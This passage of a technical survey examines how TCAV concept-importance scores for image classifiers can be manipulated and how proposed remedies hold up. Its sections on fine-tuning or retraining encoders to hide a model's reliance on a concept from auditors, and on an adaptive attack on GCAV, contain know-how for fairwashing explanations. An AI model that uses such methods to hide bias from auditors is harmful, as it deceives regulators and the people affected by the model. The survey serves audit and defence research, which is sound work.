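They froze all layers up to $l$ so that the CAV would keep its meaning. The complete objective adds a penalty on the explanation to the classification loss, which is the same form a dishonest developer would use.

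The table shows some of the results. The third column gives the fall in average absolute sensitivity, which ignores signs. The accuracies are percentages, and "with artefact" means that every test image contained the artefact.

| Network and artefact | TCAV score, before and after | Fall in absolute sensitivity | Accuracy with artefact, before and after | Accuracy without artefact, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
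| VGG-16, brightness | 0.86 → 0.52 | 92% | 49.8 → 77.7 | 78.8 |
| VGG-16, timestamp | 0.63 → 0.49 | 69% | 43.5 → 62.6 | 68.5 |
| VGG-16, hidden message | 0.84 → 0.49 | 97% | 34.9 → 57.0 | 74.3 |
| ResNet-18, hidden message | 1.00 → 0.76 | 99% | 56.8 → 71.2 | 78.5 |

Fine-tuning can move a TCAV score to neutral with little loss of ordinary accuracy. For the brightness artefact, the change mostly reflected a real drop in the network's reliance on the artefact, which now lowers accuracy by only about 1 percentage point. The VGG-16 network trained on skin lesions has an equally neutral score of 0.49, but the hidden message still lowers its accuracy by 17 points. Some of that drop may come from the noise that the message adds to the picture, but the TCAV score gives no indication of the drop. ResNet-18's score of 0.76 suggests greater reliance on the artefact, although the same kind of artefact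 lowers its accuracy by only 7 points.

The choice of CAV may explain part of the difference between hiding and removing a concept. Dreyer and colleagues added the artefact to images and measured how the activations moved. In VGG-16, their preferred CAV, calculated from the correlation between activations and concept labels, had a cosine similarity of over 0.9 with the average movement. CAVs from support vector machines and other fitted classifiers reached less than 0.6. Fine-tuning with the better-aligned CAV also gave the highest accuracy on images with the artefact. This fits the two-model example. Flattening the output along the direction in which real images move removes reliance on the concept. A developer who flattens it along another direction might, in good faith, lower the score but leave much of the reliance in place.

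*Concept Distillation* (Gupta, Saini and Narayanan, 2023) penalised the absolute cosine between the CAV and the gradient of a loss. The CAV usually came from a larger "teacher" network and was translated into the activation space of the network being corrected. One network was trained to classify gender on photographs of young women and old men. After fine-tuning, its TCAV score for age fell from 0.78 to 0.13. Its accuracy on old women and young men rose only from 57 to 63 per cent, when guessing would give about 50.

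Gupta and colleagues treat the drop from 0.78 to 0.13 as reduced sensitivity. By the usual reading, however, 0.13 is further from neutral than 0.78. The lower score could mean that age now has the opposite effect, or that many sensitivities are close to zero and happen to be negative.

Another of their networks recognised handwritten digits entirely by colour, and it got almost every digit wrong when the colours were reversed. Before fine-tuning, its TCAV score for colour was 0.52, almost exactly neutral. After fine-tuning, accuracy rose to between 42 and 51 per cent, depending on the variant, and the score moved away from neutral to 0.21. A neutral score is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores a concept, even when nobody has manipulated the model.

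The same technique can increase a model's sensitivity to a concept, and Gupta and colleagues warn that people could misuse it to introduce a calculated bias. They did not test whether a developer could change the score while deliberately preserving the model's original behaviour.

### Retraining the encoder

Changing the layers after layer $l$ doesn't affect the activations at $l$, so the CAV stays the same. A developer can also retrain the encoder, the part of the network up to layer $l$, which can change the CAV.

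Even rescaling one unit can flip the sign of a sensitivity for some kinds of CAV. Suppose the CAV for stripes is (2, 1) and an image has gradient (1, −1), which gives a sensitivity of 1. The developer doubles the first unit's activations and halves the later weights that use them, so every output stays the same. The gradient becomes (0.5, −1). A difference-of-means CAV becomes (4, 1), and the sensitivity is still 1. But a CAV from logistic regression without a penalty on large weights becomes (1, 1), because half the weight on the first unit is now enough to separate the same pictures. The sensitivity becomes −0.5.

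With a difference-of-means CAV, the TCAV score does not change if an invertible matrix $A$ transforms the layer's activations and the later layers undo it. The CAV $v$ becomes $Av$ and the gradient $g$ becomes $(A^{-1})^\top g$, so their product is still $g \cdot v$. The magnitude score also stays the same, unless the auditor rescales the CAV to length 1. CAVs from fitted classifiers have no such guarantee. *Navigating Neural Space* found a related weakness without any attacker. In a controlled example where the model ignored the concept, a CAV of the difference-of-means type correctly gave zero sensitivity, but a fitted classifier's CAV gave sensitivities that varied with the experimental settings.

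Non-linear changes can also defeat the difference of means. Suppose the non-concept examples have mean (1, 1), and a retrained encoder maps half of the striped pictures to (2, 1) and the other half to (0, 1). The striped mean is then also (1, 1), so the CAV has length zero, apart from chance variation. Later layers can still detect stripes from how far the first unit's activation is from 1. An auditor who checked the accuracy of the CAV's classifier would probably conclude that this layer hardly encodes stripes.

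A concept can also be visible in one layer and hard to find in another. *Explaining Explainability* points out that a CAV measures sensitivity in a specific layer, not the whole model, and presents evidence that concept directions are inconsistent across layers. Testing several layers would make a concept harder to hide, because the developer would have to disguise it in all of them. No one appears to have published an attempt to train an encoder for this purpose, so the resulting loss of accuracy is unknown.

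Encoders can also distort concepts unintentionally. The network that recognised digits by colour was trained on data in which every zero was red. The CAV that Gupta and colleagues computed for "red" in that network did not separate redness from red zeros. The teacher network, trained on a much wider range of images, produced a CAV that matched red more cleanly. A developer who controls the training data could perhaps cause such distortion on purpose.

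### Hidden or removed reliance

A low score after fine-tuning can mean that the model no longer uses the concept, or that it still uses it but the score no longer detects this. Predictions can distinguish these cases, but only on suitable inputs. With the CAV (2, 0), the model whose zebra logit is the second unit and a third model that recognises zebras by their ears both have a sensitivity of 0 to stripes. Their predictions may also agree on ordinary zebra photographs, because zebras have both stripes and zebra ears. On a picture of a horse with painted stripes, the zebra logit rises only in the model that uses stripes.

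A dishonest developer wants to preserve the model's predictions, so the model's reliance on the concept should still be visible in images where the concept appears without its usual class, or the class without the concept. Dreyer and colleagues added the artefact to images of every class, and Gupta and colleagues used faces that reversed the link between age and gender. A tester could also disturb the parts of an image that show the concept, much as Heo and colleagues did with pixels. These tests show how much the concept affects the output for the inputs tried, which a gradient at ordinary images cannot establish.

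Regulators who can run the model on their own inputs could detect the hidden bias without the original model or its training data, although Heo and colleagues argue otherwise. In Heo and colleagues' experiment, disturbing parts of the pictures exposed the false maps. Theyipicked those parts using the original network's maps, but an auditor who already has a concept in mind knows what to vary.

Findings on how well auditors can detect fairwashing in other kinds of explanation are mixed. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated an earlier attack that hides discriminatory behaviour and found that one quality measure, AXE, always rated the correct explanations above the manipulated ones. But *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that, in general, no method can eliminate fairwashing.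 *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a proof that fairwashing remains possible even when anyone can observe the predictions, if the auditor relies on explanations computed after training instead of inspecting the model directly.

Tests that vary the concept are also limited by how hard it can be to change the concept alone. It is easy to add a timestamp to a photograph, but much harder to change only a person's apparent age or one sign of disease in a scan. If the edited picture also differs in other ways, a change in the prediction may have nothing to do with the concept.

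## More robust ways to compute the concept direction

Attacks on the concept examples and the comparison set work by changing the CAV's direction, so one possible remedy is to compute the CAV differently. Papers that propose this often call the result robust, which can mean either that the CAV stays the same when the user redraws the random comparison images or that it withstands deliberate tampering with the inputs. Researchers have mostly tested whether it stays the same across redraws. GCAV appears to be the only reformulation tested against token pushing, and only in a single case.

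### Pushing the two sets of examples apart

The name *Adversarial TCAV* refers to the method's main tool, an adversarial perturbation, more than to any attacker. The basic version, A-CAV, alters every concept and comparison image before it reaches layer $l$:

$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x h_k(x)\big)$$

Here $h_k$ is the output for the class $k$ that the network already predicts for that image. The formula is the same as a one-step gradient attack, except that the step makes the network more confident instead of less. Concept pictures and random pictures usually get different predictions, so the step should make the two groups easier for a linear classifier to separate. The user then trains ten classifiers on different random examples and averages their directions.

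A second version, OA-CAV, also changes the comparison activations. It describes the space spanned by the concept activations with perpendicular unit vectors $b_j$, and subtracts from each comparison activation $q$ everything that lies in that space:

$$q^{\perp} = q - \sum_j (q\cdot b_j)\,b_j$$

The classifier's comparison examples come from what remains, so they share no direction with the concept examples.

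The researchers tested both versions on three networks fine-tuned to recognise 20 ImageNet classes. For the concept "fins", they ranked the test images by sensitivity and measured recall, the share of shark pictures that the ranking recovered. For "tail" and "fur", they measured the recall of cat pictures. The table gives the mean recall in per cent over 50 random seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets.

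| Network and concept | Ordinary CAV | A-CAV | OA-CAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, fins | 18.35 (11.08) | 76.83 (3.44) | 79.66 (3.49) |
| VGG16, tail | 51.92 (20.85) | 80.60 (6.40) | 67.08 (12.88) |
| VGG16, fur | 42.92 (10.55) | 56.36 (3.98) | 50.96 (7.42) |
| ResNet18, fins | 43.89 (19.28) | 62.34 (6.04) | 66.51 (12.29) |
| ResNet18, tail | 67.26 (14.79) | 77.11 (4.17) | 72.87 (6.67) |
| ResNet18, fur | 56.11 (17.87) | 71.83 (4.62) | 76.92 (8.11) |
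| AlexNet, fins | 36.87 (22.16) | 64.72 (11.02) | 65.56 (7.58) |
| AlexNet, tail | 41.79 (14.56) | 60.06 (5.23) | 47.31 (11.09) |

The table leaves out AlexNet's results for fur because the published numbers are identical to VGG16's. One set must be a copying error, probably AlexNet's, since the accompanying text describes a different result for that network.

Both versions raise recall and reduce its spread in all eight rows. The improvement can be very large, as with fins in VGG16. OA-CAV varies more than A-CAV in seven of the eight rows, and the researchers attribute this to the strict separation of the two sets.

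### What fifty random seeds measure

*Adversarial TCAV* defines robustness as consistent recall across random seeds. By that standard, a method that always returned the same wrong direction would be perfectly robust. Averaging does not help against token pushing, because every run uses the same altered concept pictures. The A-CAV step could make matters worse. If the attack has changed the class the network predicts for the concept pictures, the step pushes them further towards the new class. *Adversarial TCAV* does not test attacks on the concept examples, so the size of this effect is unknown.

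High recall also doesn't prove that the CAV gives a correct importance score. Let $J$ be the matrix that records how each activation responds to each pixel, and $g$ the gradient of the predicted class's output at layer $l$. The A-CAV step changes an image's activations by about $\epsilon J\,\mathrm{sgn}(J^\top g)$, and the dot product of this change with the gradient is

$$\epsilon\, g^\top J\,\mathrm{sgn}(J^\top g) = \epsilon\,\|J^\top g\|_1 \ge 0$$

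The step therefore moves each concept picture towards its predicted class. If the network classifies the pictures of fins as sharks, the CAV will point partly towards "shark" as well as fins. That would help the CAV detect sharks, but it would also tend to inflate the TCAV score of fins for sharks.

The two-unit example shows how this could mislead an auditor. Suppose the concept is "grass", the example pictures happen to contain zebras, and their mean activation is (1, 1.5). With the usual comparison mean of (1, 1), the CAV is (0, 0.5), the TCAV score for "zebra" is 0.6 and the magnitude score is 0.01. If the step moves the grass mean to (1.5, 1.5) and leaves the comparison mean unchanged, the CAV becomes (0.5, 0.5). The TCAV score rises to 0.8, the same as for unmanipulated stripes, and the magnitude score rises to 0.26, even though the network's use of grass hasn't changed.

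*Adversarial TCAV* includes one test in which the images being explained were adversarial. The researchers altered test images until the network misclassified them, and measured how far the images moved from the CAV as the perturbation grew. The images stayed closer to the A-CAV than to the ordinary CAV. Distance was measured as the inverse of sensitivity, so doubling a CAV's length would halve its apparent distance, and the comparison therefore depends on both vectors having the same length. The attack was also designed to change the predicted class, not the concept score. Even if the result holds, a CAV that responds less to adversarial images would be less useful for detecting them through unusual concept scores, as Kim and colleagues wanted to do.

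OA-CAV might protect against a manipulated comparison set, although nobody has tested this. In a simplified version with a difference-of-means CAV, suppose the concept space is the line through the striped mean, (3, 1). The subtraction turns an unmanipulated comparison mean of (1, 1) into (−0.2, 0.6), which gives a CAV of (3.2, 0.4). It turns the manipulated comparison mean of (5, 1), which reversed the ordinary CAV, into (0.2, −0.6), which gives a CAV of (2.8, 1.6). Both CAVs produce a TCAV score of 0.8, so the manipulation no longer reverses the result.

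The drawback is the same as for dropping the comparison set. The direction still includes what all pictures have in common, so random pictures can score as high as pictures of stripes. A significance test based on random concepts scoring 0.5 would no longer work.

### One direction for all layers

Global Concept Activation Vector (GCAV) addresses the disagreement between layers. He and colleagues start with an ordinary CAV for each layer and train their method in three stages.

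Since layers differ in size, each gets its own autoencoder, a pair of small networks of which one compresses the CAV and the other, the decoder, restores it. All the compressed CAVs have the same length, 4,096 numbers for GoogleNet. The next stage aligns them by contrastive learning, which pulls related vectors together and pushes unrelated ones apart. For a compressed CAV $z_a$, the related vector $z_p$ represents the same concept at another layer, and the unrelated vectors $z_n$ come from CAVs fitted to two sets of random pictures. The loss is

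$$L_{\text{NCE}} = -\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_a,z_p)/\tau}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_a,z_p)/\tau}+\sum_n e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_a,z_n)/\tau}}$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes near matches from distant ones.

Finally, an attention module, which learns how much weight to give each layer's vector in view of the others, merges them into one. The decoders translate this global vector back into a direction for each layer, and the user computes TCAV scores $s_1,\dots,s_L$ with those directions. The merging stage minimises

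$$L = \lambda_{\text{var}}\,\mathrm{Var}(s_1,\dots,s_L) + \lambda_{\text{cons}}\,L_{\text{cons}}$$

The first term penalises differences between the layers' scores. The second, a consistency loss, keeps the decoded directions close to those the decoders produce from the separate aligned vectors.

The scores become much more even across layers. For dots and zebras in GoogleNet, their standard deviation fell from 0.218 to 0.019. He and colleagues argue that this also makes GCAV harder to attack, because an attack on a single layer has less influence on a vector that combines many layers.

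### GCAV against token pushing

They tested the claim on GoogleNet (also called InceptionV1). A targeted token-pushing attack altered pictures of dots so that their activations at layer mixed5a moved towards those of striped pictures. The table shows the results alongside the scores He and colleagues report for unaltered pictures of zigzags and stripes. All scores are for the class "zebra".

| Score | Dots, clean | Dots, attacked | Zigzags, clean | Stripes, clean |
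|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV at mixed5a | 0.52 | 0.96 | – | – |
| TCAV, mean over layers | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.647 | 0.783 |
| GCAV at mixed5a | 0.38 | 0.49 | – | – |
| GCAV, mean over layers | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.503 | 0.699 |

GCAV reduces the effect of the attack. The increase is 0.11 instead of 0.44 at mixed5a, and 0.16 instead of 0.29 in the mean. After the attack, dots look important with ordinary TCAV but close to neutral with GCAV. However, before the attack, dots counted against "zebra" with GCAV, and the attack removes that finding.

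Averaged over the layers, attacked dots still score below clean stripes with both methods. The remaining gap is 0.03 under TCAV, a tenth of the original, and 0.17 under GCAV, about half of the original. Attacked dots do overtake zigzags, by about 0.10 under TCAV and 0.03 under GCAV. An auditor using GCAV would still correctly identify the most important pattern but would get the full ranking wrong.

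This result covers one concept, one class and one network, with no margins of error for the attacked scores. GoogleNet is also the network in which clean stripes stand out most. In ResNet50V2, stripes and zigzags tie at 0.597 under GCAV and dots score 0.479. If an attack raised the score for dots by 0.16 there too, dots would overtake both.

The explanation for GCAV's resistance is also doubtful. He et al. describe attacks that disturb a particular layer, but token pushing alters the pictures, which then pass through the whole network. If only mixed5a had changed, its increase of 0.44 would have raised the mean over, say, nine layers by about 0.05, but the TCAV mean rose by 0.29. Brown and Kvinge had also found that pictures altered for one layer lowered scores at others. GCAV therefore combines CAVs that the attack has already largely corrupted, and the attack raises GCAV's mean score by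 more than its score at the targeted layer.

### An attacker who knows about the fusion

The attack that He and colleagues used makes no allowance for GCAV. An adaptive attacker could push each picture towards stripes at all the layers together:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_{l=1}^{L} w_l\,\big\|f_l(x_i+\delta)-\mu^{l}_{\text{striped}}\big\|$$

The weights $w_l$ let the attacker concentrate on the layers that influence the global vector most. Suppose the attack brings the CAV for dots within a distance $d_l$ of the CAV for stripes at each layer. Suppose also that GCAV's networks, once trained, never magnify a change in their inputs by more than a factor $K$. The global directions for dots and stripes, decoded at any layer, then differ by at most

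$$K\sqrt{\sum_{l=1}^{L} d_l^2}$$

As the distances shrink, the score for dots must approach the score for stripes, which averages about 0.70. Combining layers cannot prevent this, because no unmanipulated layer is left to correct the others. The attack is difficult because one small perturbation has to work at every layer. Nobody seems to have published an experiment testing whether this is possible within a limit such as 8/255.

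The answer may also depend on when GCAV's networks are trained. He et al. do not specify whether they retrained the networks after altering the pictures. If the networks were trained on clean concepts and then frozen, attacked CAVs might differ from the training data and produce unpredictable directions. If the networks were retrained on attacked CAVs, the variance term could smooth away the evidence that something was wrong at one layer. In their test, the attacked layer's score was 0.21 above the average under TCAV but 0.04 below it under GCAV. An auditor comparing layers might have noticed the gap under TCAV, though clean TCAV scores for dots vary by about as much.

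### What agreement between layers costs

Scores can differ between layers for good reasons. Early layers tend to respond to edges and textures and later ones to whole objects, so a texture may count towards "zebra" at one depth and hardly matter at another. The variance term penalises this difference just as it penalises noise. When He and colleagues removed the consistency loss, the scores for stripes collapsed to about 0.5 at every layer, so they agreed almost perfectly but contained no information about stripes.

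Even with the consistency loss, the result depends on how much weight each term gets. The table shows the mean score for stripes and zebras in GoogleNet, and its standard deviation across layers, for the settings tested.

| Method and setting | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TCAV | 0.783 | 0.185 |
| GCAV, recommended setting | 0.699 | 0.042 |
| GCAV, variance and consistency weighted 1:1 | 0.841 | 0.172 |
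| GCAV, variance and consistency weighted 1:3 | 0.820 | 0.192 |
| GCAV, contrastive and consistency weighted 1:1 | 0.643 | 0.107 |
| GCAV, contrastive and consistency weighted 3:1 | 0.510 | 0.143 |

The recommended setting weights variance over consistency by 3:1 in the merging stage and consistency over the contrastive loss by 3:1 in the alignment stage. Most of the gain in stability disappears when variance and consistency get equal weight. More worryingly for an audit, changing the settings moves the score between 0.51 and 0.84 for the same striped pictures and network. A developer who runs GCAV could therefore make stripes look neutral or decisive without changing the pictures or the network, so an auditor would have to fix the settings in advance.

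GCAV also uses the explained images to compute the CAV, because its variance term depends on the scores of class images and therefore on their gradients. This may give an attacker a new way to influence the concept direction, by controlling the explained images used in training or the layers that determine those gradients.

### PatternCAV and robust averages

PatternCAV, the difference of the two means, is simpler and has no such settings to tune. *Navigating Neural Space* found that it aligned better with the true concept direction than fitted CAVs did. The paper also compared their TCAV scores on synthetic birds, where exactly one body part identified each class, so the network had to use it. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, two of the three networks in the main comparison, PatternCAV's scores were as far from neutral as possible, and the fitted CAVs' scores were not. Most of the fitted classifiers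 were more than 90 per cent accurate on unseen examples, so their accuracy did not reveal that the directions were poor. However, the comparison treats scores of 0 and 1 as equal, so it measures whether the method detects an influence but not whether it gets the sign right.

*Navigating Neural Space* also proves that random noise in the activations leaves PatternCAV unchanged on average. The proof shows exactly where the protection ends. Let $\eta_C$ and $\eta_N$ be the changes to the concept and non-concept activations. The expected CAV becomes

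$$\mathbb{E}[\hat v] = \mu_C-\mu_N+\mathbb{E}[\eta_C]-\mathbb{E}[\eta_N]$$

Noise that averages to zero and changes that move both sets equally have no effect on this expression. Token pushing moves only the concept examples, all towards the same point, so its effect does not average out. Even pixel noise that averages to zero can have an effect, because a non-linear layer may turn it into a change in the mean.

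PatternCAV should be more robust than fitted CAVs to accidental labelling errors. When the researchers mislabelled a growing share of examples, its direction stayed accurate while theirs quickly got worse. No one appears to have published a test of token pushing on PatternCAV.

An auditor who fears that someone has altered part of the concept set could try a robust average. Anderson and colleagues tested several on steering data, and only the Lee–Valiant estimator undid much of the damage. Most of the others gave almost the same direction as the ordinary mean of the corrupted data, and some found no outliers. They suspect that the activations do not follow the bell-shaped distribution these methods assume, and that outliers are harder to find when there are more dimensions than examples. They trained on 800 pairs of examples, and increasing the number to 8,068 did not solve the problem. The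 shortage of examples is worse for a TCAV user with 40 pictures.

Even the Lee–Valiant estimator could fail when the intruding examples resembled the real ones. When wealth-seeking was the intended behaviour and power-seeking was the intruder, the estimator treated genuine examples as outliers and moved the direction closer to power-seeking. An attacker who mixes zigzags into a set of stripes might benefit from the same error.

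Steering results may also understate how serious corruption is for TCAV. Anderson and colleagues found that steering works over a range of directions around the intended one, but a sensitivity score changes sign as soon as the angle between the CAV and the image's gradient crosses 90 degrees. If that angle is already close to 90 degrees, a slight turn of the CAV is enough to change the sign.

### Regions instead of directions

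*Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) replaces the single direction with a region of activation space. Pictures of tigers and zebras both show stripes, but their activations in a layer may form separate clusters, with no flat boundary dividing both clusters from the pictures without stripes. The method therefore fits a curved boundary around the concept examples. Its score, TCAR, is the share of the class's images whose activations fall inside this region.

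TCAR uses no gradients, so changing the layers after $l$ cannot alter its scores. But for the same reason, the scores do not measure whether those layers use the concept. "Blue sky" could score highly for "zebra" just because most zebra photographs include blue sky.

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the method on adversarial images of handwritten digits, with concepts such as loops and vertical lines. They knew which digits had which features, so they could compare the TCAR scores with the true proportions. The correlation was 0.99 with clean images, stayed at 0.99 when a fifth of the images were adversarial, and fell to 0.90 when all were. As with *Adversarial TCAV*, the attack altered only the images being explained and aimed to change the predicted class.

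A correlation over many scores can also stay high when one score is badly wrong, and an attacker usually needs to falsify only one. With ten digits and four concepts, there are 40 scores. If half should be 1 and half should be 0, reversing one still leaves a correlation of about 0.95.

The method's definition of concept density suggests how such an attack on the concept examples might work. At a point $a$ in the layer, the density is

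$$\rho(a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\kappa(a,a_i^{C})-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\kappa(a,a_j^{N})$$

where $\kappa$ is large for points that lie close together and nearly zero for distant ones. A positive density means that concept examples predominate nearby. Suppose an attacker pushes four of 40 corgi pictures into the middle of the honeycomb images, where there are no comparison examples. For a difference-of-means CAV, altering a tenth of the pictures moves the CAV only a tenth of the way towards honeycombs. The density among the honeycomb images, however, becomes positive at once, and the region for "corgi" could grow to include them. The support vector classifier that Crabbé and van der Schaar use in practice might treat the four pictures as errors and ignore them, depending on its settings. Nobody appears to have tried the attack, so there is no evidence that regions are safer than directions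 when someone tampers with the concept examples.

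## More robust scores and significance tests

Two other reformulations keep the CAV and change what the user computes from it. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* proposes Robust Concept Activation Vectors (RCAV), which replaces the gradient with a step along the CAV and uses a stricter significance test. In 2026, Schnoor and colleagues proposed α-TCAV, which replaces the count of positive signs with a smooth average. Both are designed to reduce errors that arise by chance. Nobody appears to have published an attack on either, so their robustness to manipulation can only be judged by calculation.

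### A step along the concept direction

TCAV's sensitivity score is a slope, so it predicts the effect of a very small step. RCAV takes a step of fixed length $\eta$ and runs the rest of the network again. If $\pi_k(a)$ is the probability the network gives class $k$ when layer $l$ has activations $a$, the score for one image is

$$r(x) = \pi_k\!\left(f_l(x) + \eta\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}\right) - \pi_k\big(f_l(x)\big)$$

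The score for the class is again a share of images, shifted so that zero is neutral:

$$R = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : r(x) \ge 0\}|}{|X_k|} - 0.5$$

RCAV counts ties as positive, while TCAV counts them as negative. A concept with no effect on the output for any image would therefore get the highest possible RCAV score and the lowest possible TCAV score, although exact ties should be rare in a real network.

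Using probabilities instead of logits completely blocks the manipulation that adds the same function to every logit, because the softmax cancels that function wherever the step ends.

### Ranking single images

RCAV's designers tested whether its scores for individual images reflected how much a concept affected each prediction. They trained a network on images of lymph node tissue after raising the contrast of the cancerous samples, so that the network could use contrast as a shortcut. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3 per cent and measured how far the prediction moved. For every pair of images, they checked whether the concept score correctly identified the one whose prediction moved more. RCAV ordered 92 per cent of pairs correctly and TCAV 45 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

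The figure of 45 per cent comes from one early layer. At three later layers, TCAV ordered 68 to 70 per cent of pairs correctly and RCAV 83 to 91 per cent. RCAV was better at every layer tested, by 47 percentage points at the early layer and 14 to 21 at the later ones.

The second test used pictures of clothing with artificial textures. T-shirts in the training set always had spirals, and the researchers measured how predictions changed as they blended another texture, such as zigzags, into the test pictures. RCAV ordered 64 per cent of pairs correctly and TCAV 53 per cent. RCAV worked at only two neighbouring layers of this network, probably because changing the texture moved different pictures' activations in different directions, which no single CAV can represent.

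*Robust Semantic Interpretability* attributes the improvement to the non-linearity of the later layers, which a gradient does not capture. But its test of different step sizes suggests that step size matters less than the use of probabilities. On the tissue images, a step of 0.1 already ordered 81 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 94 per cent for a step of 10. The average effect also grew almost exactly in proportion to the step over that range, as it would if the network were nearly linear there.

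Probabilities help because the same change in a logit has less effect on the probability when the network is already confident. In a two-class model, a step that raises the logit by 0.1 raises a probability of 0.5 by about 0.025, but a probability of 0.99 by only about 0.001. TCAV's sensitivity score is the same in both cases. The benchmark measured changes in predictions, so it favoured a score that accounts for confidence.

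### Comparing the concept with shuffled labels

With enough runs, even a trivial difference from 0.5 is statistically significant in the t-test of Kim and colleagues. If 500 runs average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average is more than four standard errors from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* compares the concept's scores with those of random CAVs instead of with 0.5, but it still compares averages.

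RCAV uses a permutation test. It shuffles the labels "concept" and "non-concept" among the same pictures, trains a CAV on the shuffled labels, and computes its class score. After $M$ shuffles with scores $R_1, \dots, R_M$, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\big[\,|R_j| \ge |R|\,\big]$$

This is the share of meaningless CAVs that score at least as far from neutral as the real one. In the two-unit worked example, 47 per cent of all directions give a score at least as extreme as the unmanipulated 0.8 for stripes, so even that score would fail a comparison with random directions. The comparison can be more useful in a layer with thousands of units and with a larger set of images, but a single meaningless CAV can still score well away from neutral.

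RCAV's designers tested it and TCAV for false positives on GoogLeNet, using textures for the class "great white shark" and colours for the class "apron". With TCAV, every texture and colour was significant at every layer tested. With RCAV, 13 per cent of the texture results and 5 per cent of the colour results were significant, and none were after a correction for multiple tests.

They then combined each score with each test, using textures and sharks. The table gives the percentage of significant results before correction. The test in the middle row compares the CAV with random vectors instead of with CAVs from shuffled labels.

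| Significance test | RCAV's score | TCAV's score |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation test | 13 | 60 |
| Random vectors | 40 | 80 |
| t-test | 93 | 100 |

The change of test accounts for most of the improvement. Replacing the t-test with the permutation test lowers the rate by 80 percentage points with RCAV's score and 40 with TCAV's. Switching from TCAV's score to RCAV's lowers it by only 7 points with the t-test, but by 47 with the permutation test. The percentages are consistent with a total of 15 results (three textures at five layers), in which case 13 per cent would be two results and 60 per cent would be nine.

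These may not have been false positives. The designers chose the two pairs because they looked unrelated, but acknowledge that they do not know whether the network uses colour for aprons or texture for sharks. A shark's smooth skin, or the water around it, could plausibly affect the prediction. If so, some of TCAV's positive results were correct and RCAV missed a real effect.

Rahman and colleagues tested TCAV on classifiers for which the correct answer was better known. They trained 16 skin-lesion classifiers, each to detect one chosen concept, and TCAV identified the right concept in 11. For a classifier trained on shuffled diagnoses, TCAV's largest effect was still 0.83 times the typical value for real melanoma classifiers, while their rule allowed at most 0.25. This supports the suspicion that TCAV shows effects where there are none, although they later concluded that one such classifier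 was too few to rank methods. They tested neither RCAV nor α-TCAV.

### Why a count of signs stays unstable

α-TCAV addresses a different problem. Suppose a concept has no true effect on a zebra image. The estimated sensitivity will not be exactly zero, because the CAV comes from a limited number of examples. It will fall slightly above zero about half the time and slightly below it otherwise. More examples bring the estimate closer to zero but leave the odds even. The hard count turns each outcome into a full vote for or against the concept, so the variance of the vote stays at 1/4, the largest possible for a quantity between 0 and 1.

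A weak effect causes nearly the same problem. If the true sensitivity is 0.02 times the standard deviation that a single example contributes, the vote has the right sign only 58 per cent of the time with 100 examples. Raising that to 98 per cent would take 10,000 examples.

Averaging over the images of a class does not solve this, because they all share one CAV. If the CAV's direction changes slightly, the directional derivatives of many borderline images can change sign together. In most of the experiments in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant as the number of random examples grew, even though the CAV became more stable.

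α-TCAV gives each image a soft vote:

$$\text{TCAV}_\alpha = \frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{x \in X_k} \Phi\big(\alpha\, S(x)\big)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. It rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero, so a sensitivity near zero counts as about 0.5. A very large $\alpha$ restores the hard count, and an $\alpha$ near zero gives every concept a score of 0.5.

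### Two settings for α

Schnoor and colleagues recommend dividing each image's sensitivity $S(x)$ by its standard error, because a single $\alpha$ would treat all images as equally uncertain. The standard error is $\tau(x) = \sqrt{g^\top \Sigma\, g}$, where $g$ is the image's gradient and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the CAV. Each image's vote is then $\Phi(\kappa\, S(x)/\tau(x))$, where $\kappa$ controls its sharpness.

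With $\kappa = 1$, the vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, under an uninformative prior. With $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{b-1}$, the vote has the same average as a multi-run TCAV score computed from $b$ separate batches of examples. Its variance is never larger than that score's, and is about a third smaller for a neutral concept. Both settings need only one CAV, computed from all the examples.

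The table shows their formulas applied to a single image, with five batches where batches are used. The last column assumes a true sensitivity two standard errors above zero.

| Method | Variance if the true effect is zero | Average vote for a clear positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hard count, one CAV | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Hard count, average of five batches | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Soft vote, κ = 1/2 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
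| Soft vote, κ = 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

None of the variances shrinks with more examples. The recommended settings sharpen the curve as the estimate improves, so they reduce the instability at exactly zero without removing it. A fixed $\alpha$ would remove it, but the score would then depend on the length of the CAV.

The last column also shows that splitting the examples into batches moves the score towards neutral. With 20 batches, the average vote would be only 0.67. A developer could therefore make an important concept look weaker by using more batches, without changing any images or model weights. Schnoor and colleagues advise against splitting the examples partly for this reason, whereas *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* recommends several modest runs. The case for one CAV with soft votes is strong if the sensitivities are normally distributed and the covariance is known,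 but in practice the user has to estimate the covariance from the same limited examples.

The main experiment used bird photographs, with ten attributes and ten species. For each setting, Schnoor and colleagues redrew the examples 250 times. The ordinary TCAV score varied most, and the score from the setting that matches multi-run TCAV varied least. Smoothing hardly changed the ranking of the concepts.

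They also compared the votes with the pooled and the species-balanced reference CAVs. The setting $\kappa = 1$ predicted the signs of the pooled reference best, while the more cautious setting generally did better against the balanced one. For some smoothed scores, the error against the balanced reference rose slightly as the number of examples grew. The additional examples reduced the random error, which made the systematic difference between the two directions more visible. Manipulating the concept pictures produces this kind of systematic error.

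### Soft votes after token pushing

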